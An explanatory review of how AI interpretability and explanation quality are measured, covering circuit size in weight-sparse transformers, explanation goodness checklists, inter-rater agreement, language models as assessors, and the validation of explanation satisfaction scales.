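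### Circuits

SAEs describe only what is active in a network. To learn how the network gets from an input to an answer, researchers look for *circuits*, which are parts of the network that can do a particular task without the rest. They test a circuit by leaving its parts running and replacing the activity of every other part with an uninformative value, such as that part's average. *Circuit size* is the number of connections, or edges, in the smallest circuit that keeps performance above a chosen level.

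*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that researchers commonly treat smaller circuits as more interpretable, but that "smallest" can mean several things. A weak test is whether removing any single part makes the circuit fail. A circuit can pass this test and still be larger than necessary. For example, if one part adds 5 to the answer and another subtracts 5, removing either one makes the answer wrong, but removing both leaves it unchanged. Proving that a circuit is the smallest possible would require comparing it with every smaller circuit, and a large network has far too many to check.

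In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to train language models that would have small circuits from the start. They trained the models on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, and they gradually reduced the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

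The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways to continue a piece of code, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a pruning algorithm searched for the smallest set of parts, or circuit, that kept the error below a fixed level while every other part was held at its average value. On average across the tasks, the circuits in sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in dense models that predicted code equally well. When the researchers switched off only the circuit, performance on the task collapsed.

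The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes (individual neurons or channels) and nine edges. One neuron detects a quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later in the network, an attention head (a component that copies information between positions in the text) finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. The circuit is about as easy to follow as the rule sets that Lage and colleagues gave their participants.

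Gao and colleagues call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability". To check it, they studied three circuits themselves, spending about a day on each. They had chosen circuits that looked simple, and the paper's main text describes no test with anyone else. One of their predictions concerned a circuit that tracks how deeply a list is nested. It averages over all the preceding text, so they expected it to fail on very long lists. It did, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is good evidence that the researchers understood the circuit, but it doesn't establish that a circuit one-sixteenth the size is generally easier to understand, because they didn't try to explain the dense models' circuits for comparison.

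Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues doubt that they will ever match the most capable systems. Other work on sparse networks is also small in scale. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses five-layer models trained on simple children's stories, and acknowledges that such models cannot represent abstract reasoning or knowledge of the world.

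Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied single weights in sparse models, including one from Gao and colleagues. They switched off one weight at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight mattered, and they accepted the rule only if it also held on new text. For instance, one weight mattered near words such as "called" and "shouted".

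They found reliable rules for 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled from the OpenAI model. The fairest comparison is between two other models, one sparse and one dense, with the same design and training text. The figures were 9.6% for the sparse model and 1.5% for the dense one. Sparsity seems to make individual weights easier to describe, but about nine in ten of the sparse model's nonzero weights still had no reliable description. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it does.

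### When the counts disagree

Sparsity in one part of a network doesn't guarantee simplicity elsewhere. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) removed weights from an image-recognition network after training, which made the remaining weights more modular but didn't simplify the computation. According to the same paper, differences in circuit size also partly reflect the method used to extract the circuits. Gao and colleagues say their pruning algorithm often leaves in parts that a circuit doesn't need. If it leaves in proportionally more of them in dense models, the true difference in circuit size is less than sixteenfold.

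Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, tested whether a model with fewer active SAE directions also has a smaller circuit. He trained two copies of GPT-2 Small further. One had ordinary training, and the other, the robust model, also learned to cope with small, deliberately harmful changes to its input. The main task was to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Both models got more than 99% of these right.

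On this task, the robust model had 1,196 active SAE directions and the standard model had 1,612, so the robust model looks 26% simpler. The table shows how many edges each model's circuit needed to recover a given share of the full model's performance.

| Performance recovered | Standard model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
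| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The standard model has the smaller circuit at a threshold of 70%. The two circuits are the same size at 80% and 85%, and the robust model's is much smaller at 90% and above. Elimadi argues that anything below 85% is too inaccurate to count as a circuit. On that view, the robust model's circuit is never larger, but it ranges from the same size as the standard model's to one-eighth the size, depending on the threshold. The figures are approximate because he tested only certain circuit sizes.

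The units also differ between studies. An edge in this experiment links whole components, each containing many weights, while an edge in the study by Gao and colleagues is a single weight. A nine-edge circuit in one study is therefore not necessarily about a hundred times simpler than a 1,000-edge circuit in the other. At 95%, the standard model's circuit contains almost half of the network's 32,491 edges, so it does little to narrow down where to look.

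### The case for counting anyway

Researchers developing new methods need to compare many versions quickly, and counts let them do so. The tests in SAEBench are meant to take at most an hour or two per SAE and need no human participants, whereas Gao and colleagues needed about a day of expert work for each circuit.

Some of these measures are also very repeatable. When Chanin reran the tests on the same SAE with different random seeds, automated interpretability scores typically varied by about 0.5%, though one version of targeted probe perturbation varied by 23%. Reconstruction error was also better than any of the more elaborate tests at telling SAEs apart. For SAEs that differed in only one setting, the tests produced almost unrelated rankings, with an average rank correlation of 0.08. A researcher choosing between two similar SAEs may therefore learn more from reconstruction error than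 from a single run of a more elaborate test.

This is a good defence of reliability, but it doesn't establish validity. Reconstruction error separated SAEs most clearly in Chanin's audit, yet in Korznikov and colleagues' experiment, SAEs with the same reconstruction score differed greatly in how many true directions they found. The counts are most useful when the researcher holds everything else fixed, including the model, task, extraction method and required accuracy, and reports results at several thresholds.

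Doshi-Velez and Kim's exception for immature methods probably still covers research on circuits. But the experiments with people used models far smaller than a circuit with thousands of edges. A more convincing test would give people circuits of different sizes from comparable models and ask them to predict what each model will do with new inputs.

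## Explanation goodness checklists

Researchers often use a checklist to assess an explanation before anyone relies on it. They can't assess it by counting the parts of a model or circuit. When a lender's model refuses a loan, for example, the applicant sees only the letter telling her why, whether the model has three rules or a million weights.

Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) published a well-known checklist in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, developed for a research programme of DARPA, the American military's research agency. It measures what they call *explanation goodness*, which assessors judge in advance by looking at the explanation itself, apart from any user's task. The assessors can be researchers or experts in the subject, but in a proper experiment they are not the system's builders. They check whether the builders are right to call their explanations good.

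Goodness differs from *explanation satisfaction*, the degree to which users feel that they understand a system after it has been explained to them. Dodge and Burnett (2020) point out in *Position: We Can Measure XAI Explanations Better with Templates* that satisfaction depends on a task and is judged by the person doing it, after they have finished. An assessor can judge goodness at any time, even before the system has users.

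Hoffman and colleagues expect good and satisfying explanations to give users an accurate mental model, which should then help them use the system well and trust it appropriately. If they are right, goodness would be a useful proxy for transparency. But their expectation is a hypothesis about users, and filling in the checklist doesn't test it.

### The seven items

The assessor answers yes or no to each of seven statements, paraphrased here.

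| Item | The explanation… | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | helps me understand how the system works | What the assessor already knew |
| Satisfaction | is satisfying | How the assessor feels |
| Detail | is sufficiently detailed | What the detail is for |
| Completeness | is sufficiently complete | What it is for, and whether the assessor can tell what is missing |
| Actionability | helps me know how to use the system | What the assessor would use it for |
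| Accuracy | lets me know how accurate or reliable the system is | Whether it reports the system's errors |
| Trustworthiness | lets me know how trustworthy the system is | What would be at stake in relying on it |

According to its instructions, the checklist concerns the properties of explanations, but four of the items are about what the explanation does for "me", and the satisfaction item is about a feeling. Detail and completeness sound more like properties of a text, but whether an explanation is "sufficiently" detailed or complete depends on its purpose. The apartment formula is detailed enough for a buyer who wants to check a price, but an auditor who wants to know which sales the formula came from would need more.

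Hoffman and colleagues say that being an explanation is not a property of statements, because it depends on what the user knows and wants. That is hard to reconcile with judging explanations apart from any user. They also acknowledge that the checklist is very similar to their satisfaction scale and differs mainly in who fills it in and when. In practice, the assessor stands in for the user but has no task to do. The checklist can still help catch bad explanations, since a letter that baffles three careful experts will probably baffle applicants too. Applicants know less than the experts, though, so they may not understand a letter that the experts find satisfactory.

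Assessors can easily misread the last two items. Suppose an explanation states that the system is wrong in four cases out of ten. The correct answer to the accuracy item is yes, because the reader can learn from the explanation how accurate the system is. An assessor in a hurry might think the item is about whether the system *is* accurate, and answer no. Two assessors who agree about the explanation could therefore give different answers.

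The yes-or-no format also discards information, so the checklist can't show which of two explanations is better if both pass all seven items. The appendix that prints the items gives no rule for combining the answers, and a simple total would treat an explanation that fails on detail the same as one that fails on trustworthiness.

### An explanation that passes but is false

None of the seven items covers whether the explanation is true of the model. The accuracy item concerns only how often the system is right. The journal version, *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), keeps the same seven items but warns that people may say they are satisfied when their understanding is flawed. XAITK's *Explanation Goodness Checklist*, a guide to the instrument from an online toolkit, describes good explanations as "veridical or accurate with respect to the thing being explained", but the instrument has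 no item for this requirement.

Suppose a lender's model refuses everyone who lives in certain postcodes and ignores income. One applicant receives this letter:

> We refused your application because your income of $38,000 is below the $45,000 that our model requires for a loan of this size. You are welcome to apply again if your income rises above that level. The model correctly predicted repayment in 91% of past cases.

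An assessor could reasonably answer yes to all seven items. The letter is clear and specific, seems complete, and includes what the applicant should do and how often the model is right. But the reason it gives is false, so if she takes a second job and reapplies with an income of $46,000, the model will refuse her again. The letter's clarity makes this worse, because a vague letter might have led her to ask questions.

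An assessor who knew about the postcodes would have to answer no to the first item, because nobody can come to understand a model through a false account of it. But independent assessors usually don't know such things, and Jacovi and Goldberg's argument that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection applies to them as much as to users. Excluding the builders avoids a conflict of interest, though it also rules out the people most likely to know that the letter is false.

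Hoffman and colleagues provide a similar example in some deliberately bad explanations they wrote to test their satisfaction scale. In one, computers predict a hurricane's path by looking up the path that past hurricanes from the same place took most often. In the good version, computers divide the atmosphere into small regions and calculate how the air in each affects its neighbours. An assessor who knew nothing about forecasting might well prefer the bad version, because it is simple and sounds sensible.

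In the loan case, an assessor with access to the model could test the explanation by changing the applicant's details. If the assessor raised her income to $46,000 and kept her postcode the same, the model would still refuse her. If the assessor then restored her original income and changed her postcode, the model would approve her. These tests take no special skill in judging explanations, and they would allow the assessor to answer an eighth checklist item, on faithfulness.

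### Agreement between assessors

The simplest measure of a checklist's reliability is the percentage of answers on which two assessors agree, but this can be misleading because people who tick "yes" most of the time will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance.

Suppose two assessors apply one item to 20 explanations. Both say yes to 12 and both say no to 2. They disagree about the other 6, with each saying yes to 3 that the other rejects. They agree on 14 of 20, so *p*ₒ is 0.70. Each assessor says yes to 15 of the 20, or 75%. If they had answered at random at that rate, both would have said yes 0.75 × 0.75 = 56.25% of the time, and both would have said no 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25% of the time. That makes *p*ₑ = 0.625, and

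κ = (0.70 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = 0.075 / 0.375 = 0.20

The assessors agree 70% of the time, which is only a fifth of the way from chance agreement to perfect agreement.

Kappa also depends on how common each answer is. If the same two assessors had agreed on seven yeses and seven noes, their agreement would still be 70%, but kappa would be 0.40. If both had said yes to 18 explanations and disagreed about the other two, with each saying yes to one, they would have agreed 90% of the time, but kappa would be about −0.05. This is a practical problem for goodness checklists because builders tend to submit explanations they think are good. Researchers should report the raw counts along with kappa for each item, and include some poor explanations in the set.

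There is little evidence on how reliable the goodness checklist is. XAITK lists this as a limitation and says that reliability data "would be of value". It also says that validity has been evaluated, but the validity tests in the 2018 paper were of the satisfaction scale. Johs (2024), in *A qualitative investigation of explanation goodness in a biomedical AI system*, had biomedical researchers think aloud while they applied the checklist to four explanatory texts, then interviewed them about the criteria. This method is good for finding items that people interpret differently, but it isn't designed to measure how often they agree.

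High agreement wouldn't make the checklist valid either. Two assessors who both judge by clarity could have a kappa of 1 and pass the loan letter.

### Rubrics that include faithfulness

Other lists of criteria do include whether an explanation is true of the model. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) identifies twelve properties of a good explanation, including compactness and faithfulness, which it calls correctness. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues used the list to review more than 300 papers that introduced explanation methods. One in three offered only anecdotal evidence, such as a few convincing examples, and one in five tested the explanations with users.

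Researchers can test several of these properties by running the model. *EXCODER* (2026), a study of models that classify sequences of measurements over time, tests completeness with preservation and deletion checks. The first keeps only the parts of the input that the explanation names, and the second deletes them, to see how the output changes. The loan letter would fail both, because the model needs the postcode and ignores income. *EXCODER* also tests continuity, meaning whether the explanation stays much the same when the input changes slightly. The letter could easily pass that test by citing income every time.

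*EXCODER* measures another property, coherence, by whether different explanation methods agree. This is weaker evidence, since two methods can make the same mistake. *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications* points out that the scheme by Nauta and colleagues covers only the explanation, not the user's interaction with the system. An explanation could have all twelve properties and still confuse a particular reader.

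Sokol and Flach's explainability fact sheet (2020) sets out requirements for explanation methods, some for users and some for developers. *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) lists twelve criteria, eight of which cite the fact sheet. These eight include whether the explanation can answer follow-up questions, fits what the user already knows, and states its own limits. The Hoffman checklist has no item for any of these three.

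### How the importance of criteria depends on use

Liao and colleagues then surveyed 35 experts in explainable AI, who rated from 1 to 5 how much each criterion matters for up to six uses of an explanation. Each expert considered one of five applications, such as medical diagnosis or loan approval. They also surveyed 32 online workers with investing experience, who did a short training task on what each criterion meant and then rated the criteria for an investment tool. The table gives the combined average ratings for three of the uses.

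| Criterion | Assessing what the system can do | Making a decision with its help | Auditing the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 4.10 | 4.22 | 4.66 |
| Ease of understanding | 4.24 | 4.07 | 3.60 |
| Completeness | 3.45 | 3.34 | 4.28 |
| Actionability | 3.78 | 3.97 | 3.34 |

Completeness matters much more for an audit than for a decision, while actionability matters less. A checklist that weights every item equally for every purpose can't reflect this. The experts' priorities varied with the explanation's purpose but not significantly with the application, so a rubric written for auditing loan models might also suit audits of diagnostic models.

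Respondents rated faithfulness the most important criterion on average across all uses (4.31), but the seven-item checklist omits it. The two groups mostly agreed, though the online workers cared more about whether an explanation suited their own needs and preferences (3.88 against 3.14). These ratings are opinions about imagined situations from fairly small samples. Someone who says faithfulness matters most may be unable to recognize it, and the survey didn't test whether explanations that met the criteria helped anyone.

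### Judging the template instead of the explanation

Dodge and Burnett propose applying goodness judgements to explanation *templates*, the programs that fill in the details of each explanation. Their example comes from a system that predicts whether offenders will reoffend and explains each prediction by citing similar people in its training data. For one person, the system predicted reoffending, but its explanation contradicted the prediction by citing eight matching people, of whom only two (25%) had reoffended.

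An assessor who sees only a few explanations will probably miss such cases because they are rare. In an earlier study by the same research group, participants saw just 14 of a system's decisions in a two-hour session. Dodge and Burnett instead ran the template on every case in a test set and plotted the percentages. Many were near 100%, but some were near 50%, which supports neither answer, and a few were near 0%. The problem arose because the explanations were generated by looking up similar past cases, which is not how the classifier worked. This made the template unfaithful, and the researchers could tell from its outputs without tracing the classifier's calculations.

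This method could also expose the false loan letter. Suppose 90 of the 100 people the model refused have incomes below $45,000, because low incomes are common in the postcodes it rejects. An assessor who reads five of the letters has a good chance of seeing nothing odd. Running the template on all 100 would produce ten letters with an obvious error, such as stating that an income of $52,000 is below $45,000. The method would miss the problem if the template could give those ten people another false reason.

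Designers can also remove contradictions without making the explanation better. Dodge and Burnett imagine a case in which 20 of 80 matching people reoffended. A revised template mentions only that the data contained 20 matching people who reoffended. This removes any contradiction, but it also leaves out the 60 who did not reoffend. Dodge and Burnett think most people would judge the new explanation worse, but admit that nobody has a way to measure how much worse. It might even score better on the seven-item checklist, because an assessor who sees only the new wording can't know that 60 people are missing.

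### Language models as assessors

Expert assessors are expensive, so researchers have started giving these rubrics to language models. *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared two models, GPT-4o and a small Mistral model, with 38 people, mostly researchers and students. The people and models identified the species of an iris with a list of important features, a set of similar flowers, or no explanation. They then rated the explanation on five statements adapted from Hoffman and colleagues. These ratings were closer to satisfaction than to goodness because the judges gave them after doing a task.

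The researchers collected 38 responses from each language model to match the 38 people, but GPT-4o's responses were more like those of one assessor answering the same questionnaire 38 times. For the statement about understanding, the *F* statistic, which compares the differences between conditions with the spread of ratings inside each condition, was 23 for people and 5,385 for GPT-4o. On a five-point scale, a value that high means the model gave almost the same answers every time.

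GPT-4o also rated the feature list and the similar flowers differently on all five statements, whereas people's ratings of the two did not differ significantly on at least four. Having an explanation affected how accurately people identified the flowers (*p* = 0.002) but had no significant effect on GPT-4o's accuracy. GPT-4o was therefore rating how much each explanation helped its decisions, even though its decisions hardly depended on the explanations. Wang and colleagues concluded that language models were not ready to replace human judges, though both models are now old.

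Later studies used more models and measured agreement more directly. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026), 14 language models and 216 people rated explanations of recommendations on six dimensions. Agreement on the ratings was low within and between models, and people disagreed with each other significantly more than the models did. But some models ranked the explanations in a moderately similar order to people. The study suggests using these models to choose a shortlist for human assessors, which seems sensible because a shortlist needs only a roughly correct order.

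*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) also focuses on ranking. It tested 14 models that can read both images and text against the results of five studies with people, and set out conditions under which a model's ranking will match the human one. These conditions compare the model's errors with the gap between people's average ratings. For example, suppose people give one explanation 5.0 and another 4.6. A model that rates both a full point too high still ranks them correctly. But if it overrates the first by 0.2 and the second by 0.8, it gives them 5.2 and 5.4 and reverses the order. A model that overrates fluent explanations more than others can therefore rank them wrongly.

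Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026), in *XAI-Arena*, had GPT-5.4 rate explanations from 1 to 7 on eight dimensions, including faithfulness, in the role of a developer, a data scientist, a manager or an end user. The assigned role accounted for about 71% of the variation in simplicity ratings but only 7% in faithfulness ratings. This is encouraging, since the reader's role should affect how simple an explanation seems but not whether it is true. They also asked 48 people to rate six explanations from a single case about a telephone customer. The rank correlation between the model's ratings and theirs was 0.69, which is fairly high, though one case is a narrow test.

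The faithfulness ratings were much less convincing. GPT-5.4 saw the explanation, some facts about the case, the type of model and the name of the explanation method, but it could not run the model. The explanation method accounted for about 87% of the variation in the faithfulness ratings, so GPT-5.4 may have been rating each method's reputation or format. The researchers also tested faithfulness directly for SHAP and LIME, two popular methods that estimate how much each feature contributed to a prediction. They removed the features that each explanation ranked highest and measured how much the model's output changed. If the ratings tracked faithfulness, the output should have changed more for explanations with higher ratings, but the correlation was −0.13.

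Removing features is an imperfect test, because models can behave strangely on incomplete inputs. The ratings did correlate strongly, at 0.66 to 0.75, with how stable the explanations were under small changes to the input. But Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues warn that the correlation may partly reflect a general difference between SHAP and LIME, and a stable explanation can still be false.

Agreement with human raters doesn't show that a language model's ratings are accurate, because people can't see inside the model being explained either. The study of recommender systems warns that both people and language models may struggle to spot false information in an explanation. A language model might well catch the false letter if it could run the lender's model with a different postcode, but a clerk with the same access could also catch it without a rubric.

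## How explanation satisfaction scales are built and validated

An assessor can only guess whether an applicant will find a lender's letter satisfying, so researchers have to ask the applicant. Many use the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, which Hoffman and colleagues published alongside their goodness checklist.

### The eight items

The user rates eight statements from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). In shortened form, they are:

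1. From the explanation, I understand how the system works.
2. The explanation is satisfying.
3. It has sufficient detail.
4. It seems complete.
5. It tells me how to use the system.
6. It is useful to my goals.
7. It shows me how accurate the system is.
8. It lets me judge when I should and shouldn't trust the system.

Adding the ratings gives a score from 8 to 40, though some researchers report the average instead. The scale is meant to measure a feeling of understanding, but only the first item addresses that directly, so applicants can reach the same total for very different reasons. One applicant might give 5 to each of the last four items because she learned from the letter what to do next and how often the model is right, but a total of only 10 to the first four because she still has no idea how the model works. She would score 30, as would an applicant with the reverse pattern of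 ratings.

The items come largely from research on trust in machines. They closely match the seven on the goodness checklist, with one added about the user's goals.

The first draft had a ninth item, which said that the explanation contained irrelevant details. It was the only item on which agreement counted against the explanation. The researchers dropped it because many reviewers found it confusing. That was understandable, but it left only favourable items. Someone who agrees with every statement out of politeness or haste therefore gets 40 points, and her answers look the same as a delighted user's.

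### What the experts judged

To check content validity, Hoffman and colleagues asked 35 people at a DARPA meeting on explainable AI to classify each draft item as essential, useful but not essential, or not necessary. They analysed the answers with the content validity ratio, which C. H. Lawshe introduced in 1975. *The Consideration of Future Consequences Scale Among Malaysian Young Adults*, a study of an unrelated questionnaire, gives the usual formula:

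CVR = (*n*ₑ − *N*/2) / (*N*/2)

where *N* is the number of raters and *n*ₑ is the number who call the item essential. The ratio is 1 if everyone does, 0 if exactly half do and −1 if nobody does.

Hoffman and colleagues counted "useful" votes along with "essential" ones, which makes the test much easier to pass. Suppose 10 of the 35 raters call an item essential, 20 call it useful and 5 call it unnecessary. Lawshe's ratio is (10 − 17.5) / 17.5 = −0.43, so the item fails. With the "useful" votes included, the ratio is (30 − 17.5) / 17.5 = 0.71. If all 35 raters considered an item useful but not essential, its score would rise from −1, the lowest possible, to 1, the highest.

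The average ratios ranged from 0.43, among raters with doctorates and among those who called themselves researchers, to 0.60 among computer scientists. If the ratios were otherwise calculated with Lawshe's formula, about 70% to 80% of the votes were for "essential" or "useful". Raters who ticked one of the three boxes at random would choose one of those two answers two-thirds of the time, for a ratio of 0.33, which is not much lower than the actual ratios.

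Hoffman and colleagues cite 0.50 as the minimum for an average ratio, and two of their four groups of raters fell below it. They argued that lower values were acceptable because their panel was relatively large. A large panel is less likely to produce a majority by luck, so this would be a fair point about Lawshe's own count, but it is less convincing when two of the three possible answers count in an item's favour. They published only the average for each group, so readers can't tell which items were weak.

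The first item, which is the closest to transparency, changed after the expert review. The experts rated "I understand this explanation of how the [software, algorithm, tool] works", but the published item is about understanding the *system*, so they never judged its final version. The difference matters because an applicant can understand every word of a letter about her income without understanding the model used to refuse her.

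Of the 35 raters, 21 described themselves as researchers, professors or research managers, three as psychologists and one as a test pilot. Expert panels are normal at this stage, but people who build explainable systems may not know how a loan applicant would interpret "complete".

### Cronbach's alpha

Researchers usually report the reliability of a scale as Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer its items:

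α = *k* / (*k* − 1) × (1 − Σ*s*ᵢ² / *s*²)

Here *k* is the number of items, *s*ᵢ² is the variance of the answers to item *i*, and *s*² is the variance of the total scores. If the answers to different items are unrelated, the variance of the total is the sum of the item variances, and alpha is 0. If each user gives the same rating to all eight items, the total has 64 times the variance of a single item, so the fraction is 8/64 and alpha is 8/7 × 7/8 = 1.

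Hoffman and colleagues report an alpha of 0.86, which is good for such a short scale, and an average correlation between items of 0.71. These two figures don't fit together. If every item has a variance of 1 and the average correlation is *r*, the total has a variance of *k* + *k*(*k* − 1)*r*, and the formula for alpha simplifies to

α = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

For eight items with an average correlation of 0.71, the simplified formula gives an alpha of 5.68 / 5.97, or about 0.95. An alpha of 0.86 would correspond to an average correlation of only 0.43. But the formula assumes that the items vary equally, so the correlation of 0.71 and the alpha of 0.86 could both be right if a few items varied far more than the others.

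The 0.71 appears to be the mistake, judging by the correlations between single items and the total, which ranged from 0.41 to 0.76. If the eight items correlated with each other at 0.71 on average, each would typically correlate at about 0.82 with the sum of the other seven, which is above that range. An average of 0.43 would give a typical value of about 0.60, close to the middle of the range.

It is also unclear whose answers these figures describe. Hoffman and colleagues report them straight after the expert review, but the experts judged whether the items were essential, not how satisfied they were with an explanation. The only people the paper describes filling in the scale are eight volunteers in a later test, too few for a precise estimate of alpha.

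The 2023 journal version, *Measures for explainable AI*, leaves out the content ratios, alpha and the test with volunteers, so it doesn't correct any of these figures. It describes the team's own evaluations as small-scale and calls for more psychometric research.

Even a correct alpha of 0.86 would not establish that the eight items measure one thing. Researchers check that with factor analysis, which looks for groups of items whose scores rise and fall together. In *Measuring the Quality of Explanations*, Holzinger, Carrington and Müller (2019) describe a factor analysis of the System Usability Scale, a ten-item questionnaire about how easy a product is to use. It found that eight items concerned usability and two concerned how easy the product was to learn, although researchers had assumed that the scale measured a single property. Hoffman and colleagues report no factor analysis of the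 satisfaction scale, so it could combine a feeling of understanding with a judgement of usefulness.

### The test with good and bad explanations

Hoffman and colleagues also tested whether good explanations score higher on the scale than bad ones. They call this discriminant validity, but it is closer to a known-groups comparison, since it doesn't test whether satisfaction is distinct from anything else. The explanations covered how phones give directions, how cruise control works and how computers predict hurricanes. A small group of experts wrote the good versions and the researchers wrote the bad ones. Eight students and junior researchers from Hoffman's institute rated them. The good explanations scored 42.75 on average and the bad ones 30.00.

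The first of these averages is impossible on the published scale, which has a maximum of 40. The nine-item draft has a maximum of 45, so the volunteers may have filled in that version. But Hoffman and colleagues say they tested the scale that resulted from the expert review, and that scale had eight items.

The significance test contains another error. The reported result is *F*(1, 6) = 0.455 with *p* < 0.08, but that value of *F* gives a *p* of about 0.5. An *F* of 4.55 would give 0.077, so the decimal point is probably misplaced. The published averages and standard deviations (3.40 for the good explanations and 11.46 for the bad) support this, because they produce an *F* of 4.55 if four volunteers rated good explanations and the other four rated bad ones.

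The corrected result supports the scale only weakly, because it misses the usual 0.05 threshold and apparently comes from four people in each group. The difference between the averages is large, at 1.5 standard deviations, but with so few people the true difference could be much smaller. Ratings of the bad explanations also varied so widely that at least one volunteer probably liked one. Hoffman and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their analyses "show that the ES scale is valid".

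The bad explanations also have different flaws. The one about phones is mostly vague. The one about cruise control is full of jargon, such as "bidirectional screw-drive electric motor", and gets part of the mechanism wrong. The one about hurricanes, in which computers look up the paths of past storms, is false but easy to follow, so a reader who saw only that version could sincerely give it a high score.

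Hoffman and colleagues' analysis covers only two subjects, and they don't name them or give separate results for each. The volunteers may have marked down the vague and technical texts but been quite happy with the false one. A more informative test would compare true and false explanations of equal length and clarity.

### Changes to the items in later studies

Researchers still use the scale, but often change its wording. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) keeps eight items and five response options, but its sixth item is about whether the explanations are useful "for the intended goals", while the original refers to *my* goals. A loan applicant might agree that a letter serves the lender's goals and still find it useless for her own.

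*Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) also uses eight items, but in the last one users say whether the explanation lets them know how trustworthy the system is, which is almost the wording of the goodness checklist. The original item is more demanding because users say whether they can judge *when* to trust the system. Someone who knows only that a model is right 91% of the time could agree with the newer version without being able to tell which predictions are wrong.

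Even the number of items varies. *Alterfactual Explanations* (2022) describes the scale as having seven items rated on five points, but numbers the points from 0 to 5, which would make six. The online text of *Measures for explainable AI* also lists seven items, omitting the one about trust, although it still names trustworthiness as an attribute of a satisfying explanation. A total of 32 would be a high score on the eight-item version and close to the maximum on a seven-item version. Averaging the ratings corrects for the number of items but can't make up for a missing question.

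Satisfaction scores may also reflect how people feel about a prediction, not only its explanation. *Explainable AI for Well-Being Prediction From Lifestyle Data* compares several ways of explaining predictions of people's well-being, including charts, text and numerical details. Participants completed the satisfaction scale and a 14-item questionnaire measuring their well-being, so the analysis could adjust for each prediction's error. Without this adjustment, a happy person whose well-being the model predicted to be low might give a clear explanation a low score. The scale had an alpha of 0.91 in this study, which is better evidence of consistent answers than the original figures because participants were rating explanations they had received.

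### The System Causability Scale

Holzinger and colleagues proposed an alternative questionnaire, the System Causability Scale, for explanations in medicine and other expert fields. They define *causability* as the extent to which an explanation gives a user causal understanding effectively, efficiently and satisfactorily in a particular context. Users again rate each of the ten items from 1 to 5. Some items are similar to those on the satisfaction scale. Others concern whether the data included all the relevant causal factors, whether the user could change the level of detail, and whether the explanations arrived promptly.

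The score is the sum of the ratings divided by 50. For example, a doctor in Ottawa rated the Framingham risk tool, which estimates a patient's ten-year risk of coronary artery disease from facts such as age, cholesterol and blood pressure. The ratings added up to 43, for a score of 0.86. The score can't be read as a percentage because the scale doesn't start at zero. A doctor who strongly disagreed with every statement would score 0.20, and one who was neutral throughout would score 0.60.

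Holzinger and colleagues modelled their questionnaire on the System Usability Scale, which alternates between favourable and unfavourable statements. They did not keep the alternation, so agreement always raises the score, as it does on the satisfaction scale. Some items are awkward negatives, such as "I did not need support to understand the explanations". The table of the doctor's ratings lists this item as "Need teacher/support" with a rating of 5, which a casual reader would take to mean the doctor needed a lot of help.

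The step from 1 to 2 on a rating scale may not represent the same change in feeling as the step from 4 to 5, but adding up the ratings treats the steps as equal. This problem affects explanation satisfaction scales, and it matters most when researchers draw conclusions from small differences between averages.

One doctor's ratings can show how to calculate a score, but not whether the scale is reliable or valid. Holzinger and colleagues said an evaluation study was under way. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025) objects that their scale puts brevity ahead of validity, and instead asks people how well they understand each feature a model uses. Researchers can do this before they write any explanations. The answers could expose a problem like the landlord's "risk index", which applicants can't interpret however well the letter describes it.

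*Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users* (2025) examined an Italian translation more closely. Experts judged each item separately, with a minimum content validity ratio of 0.49. The researchers simplified three items and dropped the eighth, which in the original says that most people would learn to understand the explanations very quickly. Dropping it was reasonable, since users would have to guess about other people to answer it. With nine items, the scale has a different maximum score from the original.

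### The XEQ Scale

The most thorough validation of these scales is in *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality*, by Wijekoon, Wiratunga and colleagues (2024). The XAI (explainable AI) Experience Quality scale, or XEQ, covers a series of explanations, such as a conversation in which a refused applicant asks what else would help and how the lender calculated her risk score.

Wijekoon and colleagues started with 33 items from the goodness checklist, the satisfaction scale, a trust scale by Hoffman and colleagues, and the System Causability Scale. They added seven items about interaction, then merged or removed similar ones until 32 remained. Thirteen experts rated each item's relevance, and the researchers kept the 18 that at least ten rated somewhat or extremely relevant. Four of those 18, including "The experience was satisfying", had 77% agreement, below the usual standard of 78%.

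Then 238 people used the scale to rate either a chatbot that recommends university courses or a system that assesses welfare applications. Each person saw either a good version or a deliberately poor one, whose explanations were less varied and didn't suit the user's questions or knowledge. The good versions scored 71 on average and the poor ones 58. Possible scores ranged from 18 to 90.

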